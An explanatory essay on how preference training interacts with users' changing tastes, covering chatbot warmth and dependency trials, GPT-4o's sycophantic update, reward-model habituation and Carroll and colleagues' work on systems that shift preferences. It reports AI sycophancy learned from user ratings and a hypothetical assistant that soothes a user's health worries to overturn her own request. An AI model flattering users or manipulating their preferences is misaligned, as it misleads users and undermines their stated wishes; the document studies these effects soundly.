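The chatbot's appeal peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, as Berlyne's inverted U would suggest. Gull chicks similarly pecked less at the thickest rods. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so developers were already approaching the most appealing level.

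The topic of conversation had a similar effect to warmth. People who discussed their personal lives found the model 2.6 points more engaging in the first session than those who discussed politics, but there was no reliable difference when averaged over the month. People clearly noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, but this made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it.

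### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but one can change without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes as much as ever but enjoys them less.

Kirk and colleagues think something similar happened in the trial. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. They asked people how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster for the warmer versions.

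But the rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model for good. Before then, "finished this week" had meant a break for the weekend. The increase may reflect this change in what the statement meant rather than steadily growing attachment. Feeling sad that something has ended is also different from craving it.

Other measures avoid some of these problems. People who had used a warm version for a month reported a greater likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. In the single-session study, the warm and cold groups differed by only 1.3 points a month later, which could be chance.

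The researchers also told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave straight away. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra, but 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in that study. The goodbye rate did not differ reliably on average between warm and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards.

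Talking to a warm version for four weeks did not measurably improve wellbeing compared with talking to a cold one. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and their social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects over four weeks. People who had discussed their personal lives had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had discussed politics.

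### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues examined whether liking and wanting moved in different directions within individuals. They estimated two trends for each person, one for how likeable and engaging the person found the model and one for the person's separation distress. Both trends rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more but became less sad about stopping. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but became sadder about stopping, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile.

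They then compared how common this profile was with warm and cold versions, using a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the profile in the warm group − share in the cold group)

The result was 23, so for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more would show the profile. The rates were roughly 25% and 21%, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The result was 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to those who discussed politics with a cold one.

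The label sounds more alarming than the measurement behind it, which depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the model. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have made people more likely to fit the profile, whichever version they used. The evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in the more usual test for a difference in either direction. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

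### Do first impressions overestimate approval?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use for training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. In their trial, the first session exaggerated the warm versions' advantage in engagement by almost a factor of three. But people still rated the warm versions higher at the twentieth session, so a developer choosing between a warm version and a cold one would have made the same choice using either session's ratings.

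The exaggeration matters more when making a model warmer also makes it worse in some other way. Suppose added warmth lowers a model's accuracy by 6 points, and the developer values a point of accuracy as much as a point of engagement. Warmth would seem worthwhile on the first day, when it raises engagement by 11 points, but not on the twentieth, when it raises engagement by 4. This is a reason to consider training on delayed ratings.

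It is unclear how far the result extends to commercial chatbots. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is much smaller than the leading models, so its jokes and personal disclosures may have become repetitive sooner. The researchers also paid people to have one short conversation a day, which gave bored participants a reason to continue and kept captivated ones from talking for hours. Outside a trial, bored users leave, so captivated users supply a growing share of the ratings. Apart from the goodbye, nearly all the evidence is self-reported.

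### Flattery in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a developer can make a model overly agreeable without intending to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

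OpenAI has not published the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen:

total reward = w₁ × primary score + w₂ × thumbs score

Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training will favour it even though the primary signal still has the larger weight.

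OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and the few users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and relied on the users' response. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. Daily returns cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they may measure wanting more than liking.

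Complaints began right away, and OpenAI decided to reverse the update within two days of finishing the rollout. The gradual decline in Kirk's trial was much too slow to explain a backlash this fast. The critics were OpenAI's most vocal users, who had probably disliked the flattery from the start. The average user in the test had liked it, but as with New Coke, the average concealed people who strongly objected. The reversal did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version the company went back to.

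In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Kirk's results are a reason to doubt that inference, since people who used a warm version became more interested in AI companionship without finding the model more helpful.

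Some users wanted GPT-4o back when OpenAI tried to retire it that month, so the company kept it for paying customers and later set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day and that some were trying to build their own copies. These people had often used the model for months, so their enthusiasm had not worn off. But they were a small, self-selected group, and their protests don't show whether they still enjoyed GPT-4o as much as ever or mainly dreaded losing it.

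### Does the appeal of flattery last?

Kirk's steering made the model both warmer and more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy while keeping the instructions about tone the same. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. The three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

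People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. Other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly, but the sycophantic version kept its lead in helpfulness and in how good people felt afterwards. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a very short conversation with each of the three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. In this case, first impressions would have predicted people's ratings three weeks later fairly well.

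This partly conflicts with Kirk's trial, where people felt less understood as the month went on. Agreement may lose its effect more slowly than jokes and claims of emotion, because it responds to whatever the user has just said. But the studies used different models and different questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user might be doing something unwise. An experiment that varied warmth and agreement separately in the same model could settle the matter.

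Two shorter studies also found that ratings improved with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their sense of closeness to it rose by about 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14. Giving the chatbot personal information about them did not change these trends, which agrees with Kirk's mostly null results for memory. Five days may be too short for a decline to appear, and the study had no deliberately cold version for comparison.

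*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day study in which users rated an emotional-support agent called PAIR slightly more helpful in the second week than in the first (5.14 against 4.94). Yet their opening messages got 3.4% shorter each day, or about a third shorter over the two weeks. They might have been losing interest, or they might have learned how little they needed to tell the agent, and message length alone cannot distinguish the two.

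### Turning to AI instead of people

The studies agree more closely that using a chatbot for personal matters makes people more willing to do so again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

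| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People's preferences therefore changed only when their conversations with ChatGPT could turn personal. The groups differed at the start, perhaps because the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, but the effect of topic on choosing AI remained when the researchers adjusted for initial preferences. In Kirk's trial, too, people who had discussed personal matters became more interested in future AI companionship than those who had discussed politics.

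In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. But Kirk's single-session group answered a month later, when the effect of a warm version was too small to detect, so the effect of one conversation may fade quickly.

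A greater willingness to confide in AI is harmless if people's other relationships do not suffer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had used the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different, which matches Kirk's null result.

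For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The associations were weak, and the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so lonely people may have turned to chatbots because they had fewer people to see.

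Kirk's trial had no group with a daily activity that did not involve AI, so some of the attachment may have been to the routine, and some of the sadness at the end may have come from losing it. A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), suggests this explanation. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

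## Fixed reward models and audiences that adapt

In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, people's first ratings exaggerated the warm versions' lead almost threefold. A reward model trained on those ratings would keep predicting the larger lead for as long as a developer used it. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style. Users encounter a model's style in every answer, so they have far more chances to tire of it or grow fond of it than they have with a single poem or picture.

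### A score that stands still

Developers do not update a frozen reward model after collecting the judgments it is trained on. Suppose judges who are new to an image generator prefer its more vivid pictures. The reward model learns to score vividness highly, training the generator on those scores makes nearly all its pictures vivid, and users then see them every day. The score does not depend on what users have already seen, so a vivid picture scores the same in the fourth month as in the first.

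The formula for hedonic adaptation, in which the felt reaction is x − r, can quantify this. Let x be the vividness of the pictures and r the users' reference level, which starts at 0 and closes half of its gap to x each month.

| Month | Vividness with a frozen model | Score | Users' reaction | Vividness needed for a reaction of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
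| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

With a frozen reward model, people's reaction fades, but the score does not show it. A developer could collect new ratings and retrain every month. This would keep the reaction at 5, but the pictures would have to become 2.5 points more vivid each month. If people adapt only partially, subtracting four fifths of their reference level, the required vividness is 5, 7, 8.8 and 10.4 in the first four months and levels off at 25, five times the starting value. Someone who joins in the fourth month gets pictures meant for people who have been adapting since the first, and may find them garish.

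Refreshing the reward model has this effect only if the new data show the decline, and comparisons may not. If two pictures have a vividness of 10 and 12.5, a user with a reference level of 7.5 reacts to them at 2.5 and 5, while a newcomer reacts at 10 and 12.5. Both prefer the second picture by 2.5 points, so the reference level cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and a reward model retrained on the experienced user's choices would be the same as before. To detect the decline, the developer would need ratings of single pictures or a measure such as how often people return.

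Comparisons reveal habituation if people tire of one style but not another. Someone sick of glossy pictures will start to pick plain ones, and a reward model retrained on those choices will score plain pictures higher. The generator might then switch to plain pictures until users tire of those too. This cycle would look more like fashion than escalation, and it could go on indefinitely without the pictures becoming more intense.

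### When people come to like the default

Mere exposure would have the opposite effect. Suppose glossy pictures start one point ahead of the rest and a month of seeing them adds half a point. The frozen reward model then understates how much people like them. A refreshed one raises their score, and training produces more of them. In the earlier example of a generator whose pictures were 10% glossy before training, a one-point lead raised that share to 23%. A lead of 1.5 points would raise it to 33%, so users would see even more glossy pictures before the next round of ratings.

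It is hard to say whether anything has gone wrong here, since people do like the pictures more. But they might have come to like a different style just as much if the first judges had happened to prefer it. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining does not necessarily free people from preferences a system has entrenched, because people may express the same preferences again.

### The fall of "delve"

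Scientific writing offers some evidence of how an audience responds when one style becomes very common. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted between 2018 and 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. In March and April 2024, other researchers publicized these words as signs of ChatGPT's influence, and from April the words became less frequent. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept becoming more frequent.

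Some researchers attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta think that a new model would have taken longer to affect published abstracts, and that authors had begun to edit the notorious words out. They also note that the papers exposing "intricate" had been cited far more than the one that pointed to "significant". The timing supports their explanation for the start of the fall, although newer models could have contributed to the rest.

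Neither explanation requires readers to have tired of "delve". An author who likes the word might still delete it so that readers don't suspect ChatGPT wrote the paper. People also seem to have reacted only to a few famous words and left the rest of the style alone. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the use of words associated with language models grew sharply across scholarly databases, often by more than 3,000% in science and engineering, and that papers containing one such word had become much more likely to contain others.

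### A phrase that wins comparisons and annoys readers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied a less conspicuous habit, the use of "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase appeared about once per 1,000 words in 2026, seven times as often as in 2019. Two recent OpenAI models used it at about twice the 2026 rate when they wrote papers from real titles and abstracts.

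Two of the researchers then judged 1,000 examples without knowing which year each came from. They found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% and none of those from 2019. These percentages sound harmless until one counts how often the phrase appears:

chance that a paper annoys a reader at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that a single use annoys the reader and k is the number of uses in the paper. The median 2026 paper has six uses, so for the first researcher the chance of at least one annoying use is 1 − 0.885⁶, or 52%. Most 2019 papers did not contain the phrase.

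In two collections of human judgments used for preference training, however, an answer containing the phrase was more likely to beat an otherwise similar answer of the same length without it. Its chance of winning was about 58% in one collection and 55% in the other. Four reward models also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length. In three of the models, the clause raised the score more in the sentences that annoyed the first researcher than in the others.

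Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training rewards the phrase because it makes a single answer seem careful, while its drawbacks build up over a whole paper and literature. A judge who compares two answers can't notice those drawbacks. The evidence is indirect, though. The open model Tülu 3 rarely used the phrase at any stage of its training, so preference training does not always create the habit. The two researchers expected the newer examples to annoy them, and of the 116 uses in 2026 papers that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

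Their results also suggest that a developer who updates a reward model to penalize one mannerism may get another that serves the same purpose. When one of the OpenAI models revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words. A similar construction, in which a sentence makes a claim and then adds what is "not" the case, rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

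### Readers of AI prose

People still tend to like AI prose in one-off comparisons. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that writers preferred an AI-written paragraph to their own in 63% of 4,503 cases. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Those who learned to recognize AI texts through feedback found them just as readable as those who got no feedback. So recognizing a style is not enough to make people dislike it, at least within one experiment.

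Twenty experts in language technology gave a more mixed response in Miletić and Falk (2026), *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* They rated passages polished by GPT-3.5 as clearer and more exciting than the originals, but expressed negative attitudes toward language models in their comments. GPT-3.5's mannerisms differ from those of later models.

Experience with writing seems to matter more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared readers with a master's degree in creative writing with other college-educated readers. When researchers prompted a model to imitate well-known authors, the writing graduates strongly preferred human writers' prose, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference. The other readers preferred the AI's prose, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The writing graduates liked AI text less when it was more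 recognizable to a detector, but this effect was much weaker among the other readers. After the researchers trained the model on the authors' books, both groups preferred its prose.

This fits the idea that people tire of a recognizable style and welcome AI prose that lacks it. But the trained readers might have disliked the prompted prose the first time they saw any. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more tolerant of writers who had used it. This points the opposite way, because we would expect them to be less tolerant if familiarity led to dislike.

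Readers also judge a text by what they are told about its source. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, some with false labels. They thought less of a passage when it was labelled as AI-written. But in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers most often chose research abstracts written by a person and edited by a model, and this preference came mainly from those who knew how each abstract was produced. Growing hostility to AI prose could reflect a change in what people think of its source, even if their response to the words has stayed the same. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow the same readers for months and test them on unlabelled texts.

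### Judges who have seen too much

Professional annotators may see thousands of outputs and could tire of a style long before the public does. One of Zamaraeva's two annotators felt that "rather than" became more annoying with each encounter. But the share of examples this annotator marked as annoying did not rise steadily. It was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% in successive fifths of the work. The other annotator's rate rose from 5% to 9%, which could be chance. Annotators may therefore misjudge how repeated exposure changes their own reactions.

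The evidence that annotators get careless is clearer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and they agreed with each other less. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes someone who classified images almost perfectly for about 120 trials and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this person as an example of drift, and accuracy in the full data set averaged 94.9%.

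Carelessness and habituation have different effects on a reward model. Careless labels are partly random, and more data will average much of the randomness away. If most judges have tired of the same thing, more data from them will only confirm it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about judges under stress, and it applies equally to bored ones. In their framework, a reward model learns an average over the states that judges were in:

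P(A beats B) = average over states s of P(A beats B, given s)

Suppose fresh judges prefer a glossy picture to a plain one by one point, so they choose it 73% of the time. Tired judges prefer the plain one by half a point, so they choose the glossy one 38% of the time. If each group supplies half of the labels, the glossy picture wins about 55% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher than the plain one, which matches neither group's preference.

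Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for such a bias but have not measured one. They note that preference data sets usually don't record what a judge had seen before, how long they had been working or when they took breaks. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the labels come from people who resemble new users, regular users or neither. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest starting annotators with short sessions and varying how many examples they see before the ones that count, both of which would be cheap.

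### Giving old labels less weight

One response to changing preferences is to trust recent labels more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model straight on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method multiplies the training loss for each comparison by a weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

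T is the current time step, t is the time step when the judge made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 steps.

They tested the method by simulating a change of taste. One reward model labeled the comparisons up to a certain point in 100 time steps, and another labeled the rest. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO learned the outdated preferences, and the new method predicted the current ones up to 20% better. It also did better when opinions on global issues drifted from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

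Discounting older labels suits changes that affect everyone, such as news or fashion, which are the causes Son and colleagues have in mind. It helps much less with habituation to the model itself, because a label's date is a poor guide to how much of the model's output the judge has already seen. Someone hired yesterday supplies the most recent labels but has an empty h. If a company keeps replacing its judges, discounting will keep the reward model close to first-exposure reactions. The trained model also stays fixed after release, while its users keep adapting until the next version.

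With ratings from experienced users, the method would track adaptation and could speed up escalation, because discounting old labels removes a lag that slows it. In the vividness example, if the developer's estimate of the reference level is always one month old, vividness rises by 1.67 points a month in the long run and the reaction settles at 3.3. With an up-to-date estimate, vividness rises by 2.5 points a month and the reaction stays at 5.

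Discounting also reduces accuracy. Halving Son and colleagues' upper bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard analyses that assume fixed preferences. The best γ depends on how much preferences have changed, which a developer would have to guess.

### Learning a person's taste from a few choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes a reward model that needs no retraining when preferences change. It takes a handful of a person's recent choices as part of its input and predicts what that person would choose next. In principle, it could treat someone who has tired of glossy pictures as a different kind of user, and so serve newcomers and regular users differently.

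The researchers proved that for the simple network they analysed, choices alone can be insufficient, even in unlimited numbers. A choice records which option someone prefers but discards how strongly. They therefore added the time each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, with suitable units, the two measurements together recover the strength:

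strength of preference = ½ × average choice / average response time

In a simulation with people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of a small language model, GPT-2, from 69% to 88%. On real data from 42 people choosing between foods, the gain for unfamiliar people was smaller, from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices.

Neither test followed people as their tastes changed. Response times could also mislead when annotators are bored, because someone who clicks through on autopilot answers quickly, and the formula would treat that speed as strong preference. Familiarity might make people faster too. Even with perfect measurements, the method only estimates what someone prefers now. A generator that maximized this estimate would be a refreshed system for a single person, and it could escalate separately for each user.

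### The earlier self or the later one

Better estimates don't settle which preferences a system should serve. The decision process that usually underlies reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give each of a person's cognitive states its own reward function, so the same picture can be worth 5 to someone in January and 1 in June.

A frozen reward model resembles what they call the initial reward, which scores everything that follows by the person's original preferences. Constantly refreshed ratings resemble the real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. For pictures that people tire of, the real-time reward seems plainly better, since a user who has tired of January's pictures by June gains nothing from seeing more of them. It seems worse when the system itself caused the later preferences. In another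 of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant's goal is her later satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she happily orders fast food.

A longer planning horizon solves some of these problems and creates others. Clickbait pleases users at first but makes them distrust later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may not. But changing someone's taste often lowers reward at first and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues proved that if a person would give a higher average reward after such a change, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause it.

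They also considered judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it. This keeps the system from getting credit for tastes it has instilled, but also for tastes it has helped people refine. Another rule accepts only behaviour that every version of the person prefers to having no system at all, and it is one of the rules that often leave the system doing nothing.

### Delayed ratings and unexposed users

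A developer who wants settled reactions can ask the same people again after a month, but this is slow and yields little data. If 2,000 people use a chatbot for five minutes on each of 20 days and then rate it once, they spend more than 3,300 hours to produce 2,000 settled ratings. At one comparison a minute, they could make 200,000 comparisons in the same time. A rating after a month also covers everything the person saw in that time, so the developer can't tell from it which answers caused any boredom. Bored users may also leave before anyone asks them for a rating.

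One compromise would be to use delayed ratings only to correct a reward model for a few features of style. Suppose new users rate glossy pictures 5 and plain ones 3, and over a month-long trial the ratings of glossy pictures fall by 2.5 points while those of plain ones stay the same. Subtracting 2.5 from the score of every glossy picture would then rank plain pictures higher, without a delayed rating of each picture. The correction would hold only for about as much exposure as people had in the trial, so it would soon be out of date if the generator learned to produce less gloss.

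The developer also needs a control group, as in Google's experiments on adverts, to know that exposure caused the loss. The drawback is that one group has to use a product the company may think is worse, for long enough that an effect could show. Rewarding variety, as Krea did within each request, might make people tire more slowly, but only this kind of comparison would show whether it does.

People who haven't been exposed to chatbot prose are getting harder to find. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), different language models shift the texts they edit in similar ways, so someone who has never used a company's chatbot has probably read plenty of prose in its style. A control group of such people would make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.
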